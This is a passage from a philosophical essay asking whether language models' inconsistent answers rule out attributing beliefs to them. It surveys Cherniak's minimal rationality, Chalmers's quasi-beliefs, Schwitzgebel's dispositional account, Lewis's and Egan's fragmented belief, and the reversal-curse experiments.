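Post-training can change the standard. If raters reward true answers, training favours internal states that contribute to truth, and truth becomes part of what those states are for. Contradictory states cannot both fulfil that purpose, so the norm of coherence applies. Hofweber and colleagues acknowledge that raters can only reward what they believe to be true. They also think a model could acquire the same standard in other ways, such as through a camera or from training text that developers selected for its truth.

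On this account, a chatbot's contradictions don't by themselves show that it has no beliefs, because they may be failures of something that is supposed to be coherent. But the model may still have no beliefs. A clock that shows random times is a faulty clock, but nobody can use it to tell the time. For an interpretationist, a model must be coherent enough for someone to work out what it believes, whatever its internal states are for.

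Gottlieb and colleagues suggest that models might be arational in a different way, as minds whose thoughts follow one another purely by association. In one of their examples, a person vomits after eating lutefisk, a Nordic fish dish. The smell still makes them queasy even after they learn that someone had poisoned the fish. Repeated exposure without the sickness can break the association, as can a new association with something good, but reasons can't. They argue that developers change models in these same two ways, since more training on text works like repeated exposure and post-training works like reward and punishment.

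They admit that talking to a model is harder to classify, but deny that it amounts to giving the model reasons. This looks like the weak point of their argument. If a user mentions that the museum now opens on Mondays, a model will normally revise its plan for the visit, and an interpreter would ordinarily call that responding to a reason. If they are right, however, a model could have thoughts without any of them being a reason for the next, and Lewis's principle of Rationalization would have very little to apply to.

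### People fail in the same ways

Suppose a student does well in one tutor's arithmetic tests but does no better than chance in everyone else's. The tutor will start to wonder whether the student has memorised the answers. Grzankowski and colleagues call the same reasoning about language models the *robustness strategy*:

1. If a model has some capacity, it should do well at every type of task for which that capacity is enough.
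2. The model fails at some task of this type.
3. We should therefore be less confident that it has the capacity, which is no longer the best explanation of its successes.

The strategy also applies to a single belief. A model that believed the Tagus is longer than the Ebro should answer correctly whichever river the question names first. Grzankowski and colleagues accept this kind of reasoning in principle but think critics of language models apply it too quickly.

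One of their reasons is the distinction between competence, which is what a system can do, and performance, which is what it actually does on a given occasion. Language models became notorious for miscounting the letter "r" in "strawberry". The model may receive that word as three tokens, "str", "aw" and "berry", without direct access to the letters, so the mistake may come from the form of the input rather than an inability to count. Some contradictions may have a similar explanation, but someone has to find it. Otherwise an interpreter could attribute any belief at all and dismiss all contrary evidence as performance errors. Thagard and Nisbett expect anyone who calls people irrational to give a supported explanation, and it seems fair to expect the same of anyone who excuses a model's contradictions.

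Another reason is that people make similar mistakes. Asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, they tend to answer "two", without noticing that it was Noah's ark. Nobody infers from this that they have no beliefs about the Ark. In a well-known riddle, a boy's father dies in a car crash, and a surgeon refuses to operate on the boy, saying "he is my son". The traditional answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. Some models gave this answer even when the riddle said that the mother, not the father, had died. In both cases, a familiar question seems to have triggered a familiar answer too soon.

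Grzankowski and colleagues also raise what they call the *specificity problem*. Whether a difference between models and people counts against a model depends on how narrowly one defines the mental state. For example, people usually feel discomfort at evidence against what they believe. If that discomfort is part of belief, a model without it has no beliefs, however consistent it is. If having beliefs takes only what Dennett's strategy requires, a chess computer has some. A critic therefore has to show that the missing feature is part of belief and not just common among human believers. Interpretationists are better placed than most to show this for coherence, since they have an argument that no one could attribute beliefs without it, but that argument doesn't establish how much coherence is enough.

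Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, respond to a blunter version of the argument. According to this version, genuine beliefs and intentions are fairly consistent and responsive to reality, and the outputs of language models often aren't, so the models have no beliefs or intentions. In one of their examples, ChatGPT 3.5 named the man who held the record for crossing the English Channel on foot, then explained in its next answer that nobody could cross the Channel on foot. Cappelen and Dever reply that people also show these failures. Eight-year-olds contradict themselves and make things up, and one may answer a question about the capital of Missouri by saying that he has been in a helicopter. Eight-year-olds obviously have beliefs, so any minimum standard for having beliefs must be low enough for them to meet.

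Cappelen and Dever then consider three ways to improve the argument. One is that a critic might claim models do worse than even a child. They cite a test in which an early model produced workable plans for stacking blocks 1% of the time, compared with 78% for people. In another study they cite, GPT-4 could name the mother of a celebrity such as Tom Cruise 79% of the time, but could name the celebrity when given the mother only 33% of the time. They accept that this objection depends on the facts, and that their reply may show only that models will soon meet the critic's standard. The models tested are now several generations old, so their scores are poor evidence either way about current ones.

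A second version of the argument appeals to how wild the errors are. Someone who says the capital of Missouri is St Louis has made an ordinary mistake, but someone who says it is "grilled cheese sandwiches" may not have understood the question. Cappelen and Dever think that a wild answer stops counting against a speaker once someone can explain it. For example, the question about the Channel presupposes that people have walked across it, so a model strongly inclined to do as the user asks has no correct answer to give. Cappelen and Dever do not claim that such an explanation will always be available.

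The third version is that models fail in easy cases, where no person would. This is close to Goldstein's complaint about the kind of errors models make, and to Stich's point about errors we cannot imagine making. Cappelen and Dever respond that what counts as an easy case depends on a system's history. People see a hollow mask as bulging outwards because human vision developed among objects that mostly do bulge outwards. A model's training may likewise have made some questions normal for it and others strange, in ways that are hard for people to guess. They concede that this would make a model's mind importantly different from a human one, which anyone who follows the principle of humanity will find hard to accept.

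The objection that people are inconsistent too challenges the rationality premise, the most important premise in an argument from inconsistency, and largely leaves the inconsistency of models uncontested. The premise has to require more of a thinker than getting something right, because models get a great deal right, but less than ideal coherence, because people don't achieve that. The required level must lie somewhere below that of people and above that of models. The subject that Stoljar and Zhang imagine reasons far too badly to show where that level is, and Goldstein leaves open how much coherence belief requires.

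## The case for attributing fewer beliefs

An interpreter could judge separately for each subject whether a model is coherent enough to have beliefs, instead of judging the whole model at once. A model that contradicts itself about whether the Tagus or the Ebro is longer may always answer that Paris is the capital of France. The interpreter can then say that the model believes Paris is the capital but has no belief about which river is longer. Under this policy, an interpreter attributes a belief only where the model's answers and actions agree however the user words the question.

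Attributing fewer beliefs preserves the presumption of coherence, because the interpreter leaves out beliefs that would clash. This resembles the more cautious of Lewis's two policies for Karl, crediting him only with the attitudes that all the best interpretations share. But it works only if a subject can fail some tests of coherence and still have beliefs.

### Some inferences, but not all

In *Minimal Rationality*, Cherniak (1981) asks how rational a creature must be to have beliefs and desires. He begins with a story in which Sherlock Holmes wants to know where an opponent has hidden a photograph. Holmes has Watson throw a smoke bomb into the room and shout "fire", and the opponent runs to the hiding place. Holmes could predict this because he assumed that the opponent wanted to keep the photograph, believed that fire would destroy it, and would act accordingly. Cherniak thinks a theory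 of belief has to allow such predictions, and he rejects two theories that don't allow them.

The *assent theory* holds that people believe exactly the statements they would affirm. It sets no limit on how inconsistent those statements can be, and it doesn't connect them with anything else people do, so it can't be used to predict their other actions. A second theory requires *ideal rationality*: a believer does everything that is appropriate given its beliefs and desires, and draws every useful conclusion. No finite creature can manage this. Cherniak says that many people had wanted all their lives to know whether Goldbach's conjecture, a claim about prime numbers, follows from the axioms of number theory. They hadn't found out, but nobody concluded that they didn't accept the axioms.

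Cherniak's alternative is *minimal rationality*, which requires a believer to attempt some, but not necessarily all, of the actions that seem appropriate given its beliefs and desires. It must therefore make some of the sound inferences that would be useful to it and eliminate some of the inconsistencies among its beliefs. Suppose we attribute to someone the beliefs that the dam will break if it rains and that it is raining. They live below the dam and want to stay alive, but they never conclude that the dam will break, so they never see a reason to flee. If none of the beliefs we attributed to them ever led to a useful conclusion, Cherniak would say that they had no beliefs.

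He adds that a believer must refrain from enough *inappropriate* actions. Otherwise a creature that acted at random would eventually qualify as having any belief whatsoever. The same precaution matters with yes-or-no questions, since a guesser will get about half of them right.

Cherniak thinks that Davidson and Dennett both move from the sensible claim that believers must be fairly consistent to the false claim that they must be perfectly consistent. Davidson doubted that anything could convince us that a man preferred *a* to *b*, *b* to *c*, and *c* to *a* without changing his mind. Cherniak replies that people often talk and act in ways that are best explained by such preferences. Dennett wrote that our grounds for attributing any beliefs to a system weaken as we uncover irrationality in it. Cherniak answers that missing an inference that would take until the heat death of the universe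 doesn't count against a believer at all, provided the believer makes enough of the easier ones.

This proviso matters for language models because the inference that a model misses about the Tagus and the Ebro is one of the easiest, at least for people. Cherniak leaves open whether some inferences are so obvious that every believer must be able to make them, but he thinks that someone who generally failed to draw the useful consequences of a belief would not have that belief. A supporter of the fewer-beliefs policy can use this to deny that the model has a belief about the rivers without denying that it has any beliefs at all.

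### Whether believers have to be consistent

Cherniak argues that an interpreter could predict nothing about a subject with unlimited inconsistencies, because for any belief it had, it might act on the opposite belief instead. O'Brien disagrees in *Gullible Yet Intelligible* (2006). He imagines a city called Gullible, whose people regard trust as the highest virtue, expel anyone who doubts another person's word, and believe whatever anyone tells them. Visitors used to tell them the truth, but recently tourists have started lying to them for fun. The Gulliblians had discovered for themselves that the world is round, and the tourists have told them that it is flat, so now they believe both.

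O'Brien finds evidence for the two sides of each contradiction in different parts of the Gulliblians' behaviour. A Gulliblian argues passionately that meat is murder, then eats steak tartare with the tourists. Gulliblians say they expect no rain but take their raincoats. At any given time they are aware of at most one of the two beliefs, and they act on that one. Sometimes they oscillate between the two and cannot act. O'Brien thinks we can still understand them, because we can imagine living under their moral code and thinking as they do.

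According to O'Brien, Davidson would accept that someone has contradictory beliefs only if most of the person's beliefs are free of contradiction, something keeps the contradictory ones apart, and the person can recover from the contradiction. One example is a physics student who calculates that his motorcycle can't take a certain bend at a certain speed, then rides home round such a bend at that speed. Davidson can allow for this student because he is consistent about most other things. The Gulliblians lack that general consistency, and O'Brien thinks they could also learn to live with their contradictions and never recover. He concludes that an interpreter need not presume consistency, either at the start or later, and that any feature of belief can be missing if the circumstances are unusual enough to make sense of its absence.

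If O'Brien is right, the fewer-beliefs policy would leave out beliefs that the Gulliblians have. But his story may depend on more consistency than he admits. Ordering the steak is evidence of what a Gulliblian believes about eating meat only if the Gulliblian believes that steak is meat and that ordering it will bring it to the table. If the tourists had also convinced everyone that steak is a vegetable, we would learn much less from the order. The Gulliblians seem to hold the contradictory beliefs O'Brien describes alongside a great many others that the tourists haven't affected, which is roughly Davidson's first condition.

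Still, the example shows that people can have beliefs about a subject even when their behaviour on it is contradictory. Like the Gulliblians, a language model has learnt from people who disagree with one another. But we know when a Gulliblian will eat the steak, when they will condemn it, and why they came to hold both views. An interpreter who knew the same about a model would have a reason to attribute both beliefs to it and treat them as separate fragments. If nobody can tell when the model will give each answer, attributing both beliefs doesn't help us predict its answers, and it seems better to attribute neither.

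### Quasi-beliefs and the consistent core

David Chalmers, a philosopher at New York University, defends a version of the fewer-beliefs policy that leaves open whether language models really believe anything. In a Simons Foundation seminar abstract, *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, he describes the systems we talk to as quasi-agents with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires, each tied to the memory of a particular conversation. In his paper of the same title, quoted in Congdon's *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (2025), he says that a system has a *quasi-belief* that *p* if one can interpret it as believing that *p* on the basis of its behaviour, using an appropriate scheme of interpretation.

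Interpretationists, whom Chalmers calls interpretivists, hold that behaving in an interpretable way is enough for belief. Chalmers only stipulates that it is enough for quasi-belief, and he calls this *quasi-interpretivism*. He points out that most philosophers don't think interpretable behaviour is enough for belief, but they can still accept his definition and use quasi-beliefs to explain what a model does. If a model quasi-believes that a certain solution would be most helpful, and quasi-desires to be as helpful as possible, we can expect it to give that solution, other things being equal.

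A person's ordinary beliefs would normally count as quasi-beliefs too, since other people can interpret the person as having them, so the term "quasi-belief" doesn't imply something inferior to belief. It also doesn't imply that the system has a mind. Chalmers calls quasi-beliefs "cheap" and says that even a Roomba robot vacuum has them if it carries a map of the apartment. Congdon objects that by this standard ELIZA could have a quasi-desire to know more about its user, so the term doesn't capture what makes a language model so different from ELIZA. In *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?*, DeVita similarly objects that interpretationism itself attributes too many mental states to artificial systems. Chalmers avoids DeVita's objection by not claiming that quasi-beliefs are mental states, but Congdon still wants to know whether a given quasi-belief is a belief.

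Calling a model's states "quasi-beliefs" doesn't remove the problem of inconsistency, because a system whose behaviour nobody can interpret has no quasi-beliefs either. Chalmers argues that "a core of consistency is enough" to interpret models usefully in terms of beliefs and desires, against the objection that they are too unstable for this. He thinks experience with current models suggests that their core is fairly extensive, although there will be "domains where they lack these states on grounds of inconsistency".

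The core supplies the quasi-beliefs that the interpreter attributes. It also determines what the model's words mean, so the interpreter can tell when two answers about the rivers conflict. Chalmers's claim about the size of the core is empirical, and researchers have run tests relevant to it by measuring how coherent models' answers are.

### Between believing and not believing

Schwitzgebel, in *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots “Believe”*, offers the interpreter a third choice on each subject, besides attributing a belief or withholding it. He thinks that to believe something is to have a certain pattern of dispositions, whatever is going on in the underlying brain or machinery. Someone who believes that plaid dungarees are hideous will tend to say so if asked, refuse to wear them, feel revolted at the sight of them, and think less of a friend's taste for owning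 a pair. Each tendency has exceptions, such as keeping quiet to spare the friend's feelings. Schwitzgebel compares belief to a personality trait. To be an extravert is just to tend to act and react as extraverts do.

As with extraversion, a person may have only part of the pattern. Suppose you moved the cutlery to a different drawer last month. You tell guests the right drawer without hesitating, but when you cook you open the old one about half the time. Schwitzgebel's account allows us to say that you are in between believing and not believing that the cutlery is in the new drawer. Once we have described exactly what you tend to do in each situation, there is nothing left to find out about whether you believe it.

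Schwitzgebel also includes conscious experiences in the pattern, such as the feeling of revulsion. A system with no experiences could therefore be an in-between believer at best, however consistent it was. To avoid having to settle whether machines are conscious, he introduces a second notion, which he writes as "belief" with an asterisk and which leaves conscious experience out. A language model has a starred belief that *P* if it meets roughly these conditions:

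- When someone asks it directly about *P*, it consistently outputs *P* or something to the same effect.
- It frequently outputs *P* when *P* is relevant to something else it is writing.
- It rarely denies *P*, professes ignorance about it, or denies what obviously follows from it.
- It commonly draws straightforward conclusions from *P* and its other starred beliefs when they matter to what it is about to write.
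- These dispositions are fairly stable unless it receives new evidence against *P*.

In March 2025, Schwitzgebel asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet which element is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table. It first answered iron, with atomic number 27, then listed iron as 26 and cobalt as 27, and finally answered cobalt. ChatGPT 4.5 sometimes stated a preference for waffles over eggs, sometimes stated the reverse, and sometimes declined to choose. Schwitzgebel thought it was probably wrong to attribute starred beliefs on either subject. But he found models very stable about widely known facts, such as that Paris is the capital of France, and thought this was probably enough to attribute starred beliefs about those facts. Those models are old now, and even then he expected the situation to change quickly.

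A graded account like Schwitzgebel's gives different results from a shorter list of full beliefs. If a model always names the right opening day for a museum but often ignores it when planning a visit, someone compiling a list has to include the belief or leave it out, and either choice hides something that a person relying on the model would want to know. On the graded account, the model has one part of the pattern and lacks another.

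Being in between is also different from being unsure. Someone with a credence of 0.7 that the Tagus is longer than the Ebro has a definite attitude. They will say "probably" each time someone asks, and will accept some bets and refuse others. A model whose answer is a flat yes in seven conversations and a flat no in three doesn't show this pattern.

### Three questions in ten wordings

Suppose a researcher asks a model whether each of three statements is true, wording each question in ten different ways and asking each version in a separate conversation. For each statement, half of the wordings call for "yes" if the statement is true and half call for "no", so a model that always says yes would affirm the statement in only five of the ten conversations.

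- *Paris is the capital of France.* All ten answers fit the statement.
- *The Tagus is longer than the Ebro.* Seven answers fit the statement. The three that don't are replies to the only three wordings that mention Spain.
- *In a certain small town, the bridge is older than the church.* Five answers fit the statement. The model has simply said yes to everything.

An interpreter with a strict threshold, say nine out of ten, attributes only the belief about Paris. On a graded account, the model comes close to the full pattern for Paris and is in between for the rivers. Its answers about the bridge fit the statement and its opposite equally well, so they don't amount to half a belief.

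Under the principle of humanity, the interpreter asks what mistake a person in the model's position would understandably make. The Ebro is the longest river that lies entirely within Spain, since the Tagus flows on into Portugal. A person who knew both facts might easily mix them up when a question mentioned Spain. The interpreter can therefore attribute the belief that the Tagus is longer, and a confusion that explains the three wrong answers. In the bridge example, the interpreter would attribute a wish to agree and no belief about the town, because most people have agreed when asked a question they couldn't answer.

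| Statement | Answers that fit | Strict threshold | Graded account | Principle of humanity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is the capital | 10 of 10 | Belief | Nearly the full pattern | Belief |
| The Tagus is longer | 7 of 10 | No belief | In between | Belief, plus an explicable confusion |
| The bridge is older | 5 of 10 | No belief | No belief | No belief, but a tendency to agree |

We can compare these attributions by using them to predict the model's answer to an eleventh question about the rivers. The strict interpreter makes no prediction. An interpreter who uses the graded account and goes only by the count would expect the answer to probably fit the statement. One who follows the principle of humanity would expect it to fit unless the question mentions Spain, which the researcher can check with new wordings. If wrong answers are just as common without any mention of Spain, the explanation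 fails, and the principle of humanity has no advantage over the other two approaches.

Ten answers are also a small sample. A model that chose between yes and no at random would give at least seven answers that fit a particular statement with probability

$$\frac{120 + 45 + 10 + 1}{1024} \approx 0.17,$$

so the score for the rivers is weak evidence of anything until someone notices the pattern in the mistakes. The strict threshold has the opposite problem. A model with a 90% chance of answering each wording correctly would still fall short of nine out of ten about 26% of the time.

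Even a score of ten out of ten shows only that the model affirms the statement reliably, and Cherniak rejected the assent theory because it requires nothing more for belief. The researcher should also check that the model uses the information. For example, if a user asks for a weekend in France away from the capital, the model shouldn't suggest Paris. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2025) proposes four criteria for finding beliefs in a model (accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use) and draws on experiments that show the limits of relying on a single criterion.

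### Where the threshold comes from

Nine out of ten was an arbitrary choice. Dennett raised this problem for anyone who requires less than perfect rationality of a believer, asking "what will guide our choice" of a lower standard. O'Brien raises the same problem for Cherniak, asking whether someone with widespread inconsistencies would be rational enough if they eliminated just one.

Cherniak replies to Dennett that the standard depends on the psychology of the subject. We have a rough theory of which inferences people find easy, and we expect them to make the easy ones. We also know that people can think about only a few of their beliefs at once. Suppose someone believes that playing the trumpet will anger the landlord, and also believes that they are playing it. If they are thinking about both beliefs together, it would be very odd for them not to conclude that the landlord will be angry.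 If they aren't, missing the conclusion is a smaller failure. In *Rationality and the Structure of Human Memory*, Cherniak develops this into an account of compartments in memory, which is close to the idea of fragments.

An interpreter could set a standard for language models in the same way, being strict about contradictions within one conversation and more lenient about contradictions between two, because the text of the current conversation is in some ways like the beliefs a person has in mind. But as Cappelen and Dever argue, a case that is easy for people may be hard for a model, and an interpreter who excuses a failure for that reason still needs evidence of the difficulty apart from the failure itself.

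Schwitzgebel doubts that any sharp line between a model's starred beliefs and its unstable answers will work. He thinks an attribution need only be good enough for the purpose at hand. Cherniak likewise defends vagueness by pointing out that you can warn someone not to sit on a fragile antique chair without knowing how many kilograms it will bear. For a pub quiz, it may be reasonable to say that the model believes the Tagus is longer, but an editor about to print the claim in an atlas should apply a stricter standard.

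The difficulty with this response is that the same model would believe something for the quiz player and not for the editor. That doesn't matter much if attributing a belief is a way of predicting behaviour, as it is for Dennett, since some people need more accurate predictions than others. It matters more to someone who thinks that what a model believes doesn't depend on anyone's purposes. Such a person can say that the model's dispositions are the same whatever the purpose and that only the use of the word "believes" varies, much as a room's temperature is the same whoever calls it warm.

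Another objection to a very high threshold for attributing beliefs is that people are inconsistent too. *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?* (2021) points out that many of the stricter definitions of belief exclude beliefs that real people hold.

### Removing one belief at a time

Many interpretationists are *holists* about belief, meaning that they think a belief is the one it is partly because of its relations to other beliefs. This makes it hard to see how an interpreter could remove one belief and leave the rest alone. Suppose a model always gives the length of the Tagus as about 1,000 kilometres and that of the Ebro as about 930, but gives inconsistent answers when a user asks which is longer. If the interpreter removes only the belief about which is longer, the model still believes both lengths but not their most obvious consequence. If the interpreter removes the lengths as well, other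 beliefs about rivers lose some of their support, and it isn't clear where to stop.

Cherniak's version of holism is mild enough to avoid this. He treats belief as a *cluster concept*. Many inferences go with a belief, and a believer can lack any of them, except perhaps a core of obvious ones, but can't lack them all. The model can therefore keep its beliefs about the two lengths if it uses them in other ways, such as converting them into miles or working out how long a boat trip would take. It lacks the belief about which river is longer, which usually follows from knowing the lengths. O'Brien's holism is even more permissive, since he thinks no single feature of a belief system is indispensable.

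Sometimes a failure should lead the interpreter to withdraw other beliefs too. If the model couldn't say whether 1,000 is more than 930, the problem would be with numbers, and the interpreter would have to withdraw much more than a belief about rivers. Researchers can look for such connections. *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?*, for example, describes tests of whether changing one belief also changes the beliefs that follow from it, and whether models treat logically unrelated beliefs as independent.

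Holism still limits how many beliefs an interpreter can remove. Unless "Tagus", "longer" and "kilometre" keep their usual meanings in the model's answers, there is no reason to think the answers conflict. If the failures spread until the model had no consistent use for these words, the interpreter could no longer remove beliefs one at a time. The model might then have no beliefs about length, and perhaps none about any subject that involves length.

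### When the core misleads

A further objection is that a consistent core can mislead people because it is consistent. A user who has watched a model answer a hundred questions like a well-informed person will expect it to continue that way, but models may closely resemble people in familiar situations and behave bizarrely in others. Similarly, when someone rationalises, inventing respectable reasons for what they were going to do anyway, it would be a mistake to call this "quasi-reasoning" because it shares a core with reasoning. The stated reasons are a poor guide to what the person will do next. Those who press this objection would rather record, for each context separately, which of the usual consequences of a belief hold.

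*Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (2024) uses consistent answers to questions as a working measure of belief, citing Schwitzgebel, but warns that the consistency may not carry over to other contexts or other ways of measuring belief. Claude models seem to care about animal welfare in many different conversations, but Congdon says that a model's quasi-beliefs invert instantly if a user steers it to act as a villain. He thinks that if a single prompt can do this, "quasi-belief" describes a prediction that depends heavily on context rather than a psychological state.

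A defender of the policy can reply that anyone who attributes a belief should state the conditions in which the attribution has been tested. This helps only up to a point, because an attribution limited to the wordings already tried would yield no new predictions, and prediction was Dennett's reason for attributing beliefs. But the critics need to generalise too. No two conversations are exactly alike, so even someone who keeps a separate record for each context has to decide which conversations count as the same context. The two sides disagree about how far it is safe to extrapolate, which is a question for experiments with unfamiliar tasks.

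The villain case differs from rewording a question about animals because the user asks the model to play a part. An actor who delivers a cruel speech hasn't changed their mind about cruelty. To test whether the model has, a user who has seen it choose free-range eggs before could end the scene and ask it to order eggs for the office. If it chooses free-range eggs again, the speech was only part of the performance. If it now picks the eggs the villain would have picked, the interpreter must either restrict the quasi-belief about animal welfare to conversations in which the model hasn't played a villain or stop attributing it.

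## The case for fragmented beliefs

An interpreter who attributes fewer beliefs to a model can lose useful information. In the example of the ten wordings, the model denied that the Tagus is longer than the Ebro only when a question mentioned Spain. An interpreter who withholds the belief has no way to record this pattern. The interpreter could instead attribute both conflicting beliefs, place them in separate fragments that are each consistent, and say when each fragment guides the model's answers. Philosophers call this *fragmentation*.

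### Nassau Street and the railway

Lewis's *Logic for Equivocators* (1982) gives the best-known example. Lewis used to believe that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east–west, that the railway nearby ran roughly north–south, and that the two were roughly parallel. By "roughly" he meant within 20 degrees, so the three beliefs could not all be true.

Lewis explains this by saying that his beliefs formed overlapping fragments, which came into action in different situations and never all at once. One fragment, $F_1$, contained the belief about the street, another, $F_2$, the belief about the railway, and both contained the belief that the two were parallel. Lewis is inclined to think that a fragment also contains whatever follows from its contents. If so, the street and the railway both ran east–west according to $F_1$ and north–south according to $F_2$.

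Lewis counts a sentence as true according to his beliefs if at least one fragment contains it. On this reckoning, his beliefs were the union of the two fragments:

$$B_{\text{some}} = F_1 \cup F_2.$$

Neither fragment contained all three original beliefs, so Lewis never believed their conjunction, although he believed each of them. More generally, a conclusion that follows from premises in different fragments may belong to no fragment at all. Lewis accepts that one could also use a stricter notion and count only what every fragment contains:

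$$B_{\text{all}} = F_1 \cap F_2.$$

By the stricter notion, Lewis believed that the street and the railway were parallel but had no belief about the direction of either. This is much the same as attributing fewer beliefs. The generous notion keeps more of what he would have said, but we can't predict from a list of these beliefs alone where he would have pointed if someone on Nassau Street had asked him the way north. We also need to know which fragment was active.

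Once the fragmentation "was healed", Lewis concluded that the street and the railway both ran roughly northeast–southwest. He gave up both of his earlier beliefs about direction, so merging fragments can involve more than keeping one and discarding the other.

### Consistency within each part

The philosopher Robert Stalnaker, who developed the idea at about the same time, applied it to action. In 1984 he suggested that all of a person's actions may be rational and "guided by coherent conceptions of the way things are" even if no single conception guides them all (quoted in Elga and Rayo 2021, *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*). An interpreter who follows Stalnaker presumes that some coherent picture of the world guides each action, but not that the same picture guides them all.

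Davidson arrived at the idea of a divided mind through a different problem, that of irrational action. In *Paradoxes of Irrationality*, collected in *Problems of Rationality* (2004), he describes a man who finds a branch on a park path and throws it into a hedge so that nobody will trip over it. On the tram home, it occurs to him that the branch may be sticking out of the hedge. He judges that, all things considered, going back isn't worth the time and trouble, but he goes back anyway. His wish to remove the danger is a reason for moving the branch. It also makes him ignore his principle of doing what he judges best, but it is not a reason against that principle. Davidson concludes that irrationality of this kind involves a mental cause that is not a reason for what it causes.

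Such causes are ordinary between two people. If you grow a beautiful flower to lure a neighbour into your garden, your wish causes the visit, but the neighbour comes to see the flower and may know nothing of your wish. Davidson suggests that parts of one mind can affect each other in the same way. The comparison works only if each part has "a larger degree of consistency or rationality than is attributed to the whole". He therefore keeps the presumption of coherence and applies it most strongly within the parts. He also distinguishes believing a contradiction, which he doesn't want to attribute to anyone, from holding two contradictory beliefs and keeping them apart.

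Davidson's parts of the mind contain desires as well as beliefs, and he doesn't say how many parts there are or how long they last. But he insists that they overlap, and an interpreter needs the overlap as much as the division. As with the yawl, two fragments can disagree about Nassau Street only if they agree about much else. If an interpreter divided a mind into parts with nothing in common, the parts would no longer contradict each other, because they would no longer have beliefs about the same thing. Fragmentation also doesn't help satisfy the presumption of truth, since putting a false belief in its own fragment doesn't make it true.

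In *Fragmented Models of Belief*, Egan considers the simpler proposal of attributing one set of beliefs and allowing it to be inconsistent, but objects that this describes the wrong behaviour. It is hard to say how anyone would act on the belief that Princeton has an impossible geometry, but Lewis presumably did nothing so strange. He would have acted in some places like someone with one ordinary map of the town, and in other places like someone with another. The philosopher Frank Ramsey called belief a map by which we steer, and Egan adopts Seth Yalcin's suggestion that it is more like an atlas.

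Many of the cases that Egan uses to motivate the atlas involve no contradiction. Lucille can't name the youngest von Trapp child in *The Sound of Music*, but when someone asks whether it was Gretl, she says "Yes, of course". Someone whose television goes off in a power cut goes upstairs to check their email on the computer. They know that the computer needs electricity, and they slap their forehead when it doesn't start. In a 2026 blog post, Wolfgang Schwarz similarly attributes a chess player's failure to see an easy checkmate to a problem of access rather than ignorance.

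Egan also adapts an example of Stalnaker's in which two fragments are active at once. Ron plays expert chess in the common room while giving his classmates sincere but terrible advice about their own games. Because he does both in the same situation, an interpreter can predict his behavior only by knowing which fragment guides his moves and which guides his advice. Similarly, in the earlier museum example, if a model always tells users that the museum is closed on Mondays but always treats it as open when buying tickets, an interpreter could attribute one fragment that guides its statements and another that guides its purchases.

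### The access table

Elga and Rayo (2019), in *Fragmentation and information access*, turn the atlas into a predictive model. They begin with the reverse phone book, which early computer hackers prized. It listed the same names and numbers as an ordinary phone book but in order of number, so a hacker could immediately find out who had a given number. With the ordinary book, that would have meant reading hundreds of pages. Information in human memory can also be easy to use for one purpose and hard to use for another.

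Elga and Rayo's main example is the question of whether any English word ends in "mt". Many people can't think of one. Yet when asked whether "dreamt" is an English word ending in "mt", they immediately say that it is, and they could have spelled it correctly all along. Elga and Rayo conclude that the solver already has the information needed to answer the puzzle, and that this information becomes available for a new purpose when they solve it.

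They call a situation in which a person has to answer or act an *elicitation condition*. An *access table* pairs each elicitation condition with the information available in it. For someone stuck on the puzzle, part of the table would look like this:

| Elicitation condition | Information available |
|---|---|
| Using "dreamt" in an essay | "Dreamt" is an English word, spelled d-r-e-a-m-t |
| Asked whether "dreamt" is a word ending in "mt" | "Dreamt" is an English word, spelled d-r-e-a-m-t |
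| Asked for a word ending in "mt" | Nothing relevant |

In the version with credences, each row of the table contains a complete and coherent set of credences. Let $P_c$ be the credences in the row for condition $c$. A person in that condition should choose the option with the highest expected value, calculated as it was for Karl but using $P_c$. A perfectly coherent person's table has only one row, so the rule is the ordinary one. For everyone else, Lewis's principle of Rationalization applies row by row.

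The table can also describe contradictions. Elga and Rayo imagine a witness who confidently picks thin, bearded men out of police line-ups but just as confidently helps a sketch artist draw a fat man with no beard. It would be wrong to call the witness unsure, because an unsure witness would hesitate. Saying that the witness believes both things is also inadequate, because the same description would fit a second witness who picked beardless men and helped to draw bearded ones. The two witnesses would behave differently, and their access tables would show how.

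Elga and Rayo reject the view that people believe whatever appears in any row, which would be Lewis's union again. They find it tempting, but they think the relation between beliefs and tables is too messy for a simple rule. As a rough guide, they borrow Schwitzgebel's idea that a belief goes with a pattern of dispositions, and attribute the belief if the table predicts enough of the pattern. By this standard, the puzzle solver believes that "dreamt" ends in "mt", despite the empty row. The witness may be in between believing and not believing that the man had a beard, and the table shows exactly what that amounts to in this case.

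### The reversal curse

Elga and Rayo also describe a man called Jack, whose neighbour Beatrice Ogden lives in apartment 23-H. Jack immediately recalls the apartment when given her name, but he can't recall her name when given the apartment. Language models have a much more severe form of this problem.

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, invented thirty facts about fictitious people for each direction they tested, such as that Uriah Hawthorne composed *Abyssal Melodies*. They wrote each fact in thirty different ways, always keeping the name and the description in the same order, and fine-tuned a version of GPT-3 on these sentences. When the description had come first in training, the model named the right person from the description 96.7% of the time. When the name had come first, it gave the right description from the name 50% of the time. In both cases, it scored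 about zero when tested in the reverse of the training order. It also gave the correct name no higher a probability than a random name, so the missing fact didn't show up in its probabilities either.

The models could easily work out that B is A when "A is B" was in the prompt, but not when they had learned the fact in only that order during training. In Egan's terms, the new evidence had updated one fragment but not another.

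The researchers then tested GPT-4 on real people, which produced the results that Cappelen and Dever cite. GPT-4 named a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, and named the celebrity from the parent 33% of the time. The 33% covers only the 1,573 cases in which GPT-4 had already named the parent, so the information was available in one direction every time. The researchers suggest that the gap arises because sentences about a celebrity's parents usually put the celebrity first. However, they couldn't inspect GPT-4's training text, and GPT-4 may have learnt to avoid revealing information about private individuals. To address the second possibility, they tested Llama models that had not gone through post-training, and found a similar gap.

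The failures also don't look like random lapses. GPT-4 got the 33% by answering correctly at least once in ten tries. The researchers also report a score of 28%, which appears to be the average over single tries. If GPT-4 had had an independent 28% chance of success on each try at each question, it would have succeeded at least once in ten tries on

$$1 - 0.72^{10} \approx 96\%$$

of the questions. It managed 33%, so it must have found some names nearly every time and most of the others never. An interpreter who leaves a cell of the table empty for a particular parent describes this better than one who adds the same amount of noise to every belief.

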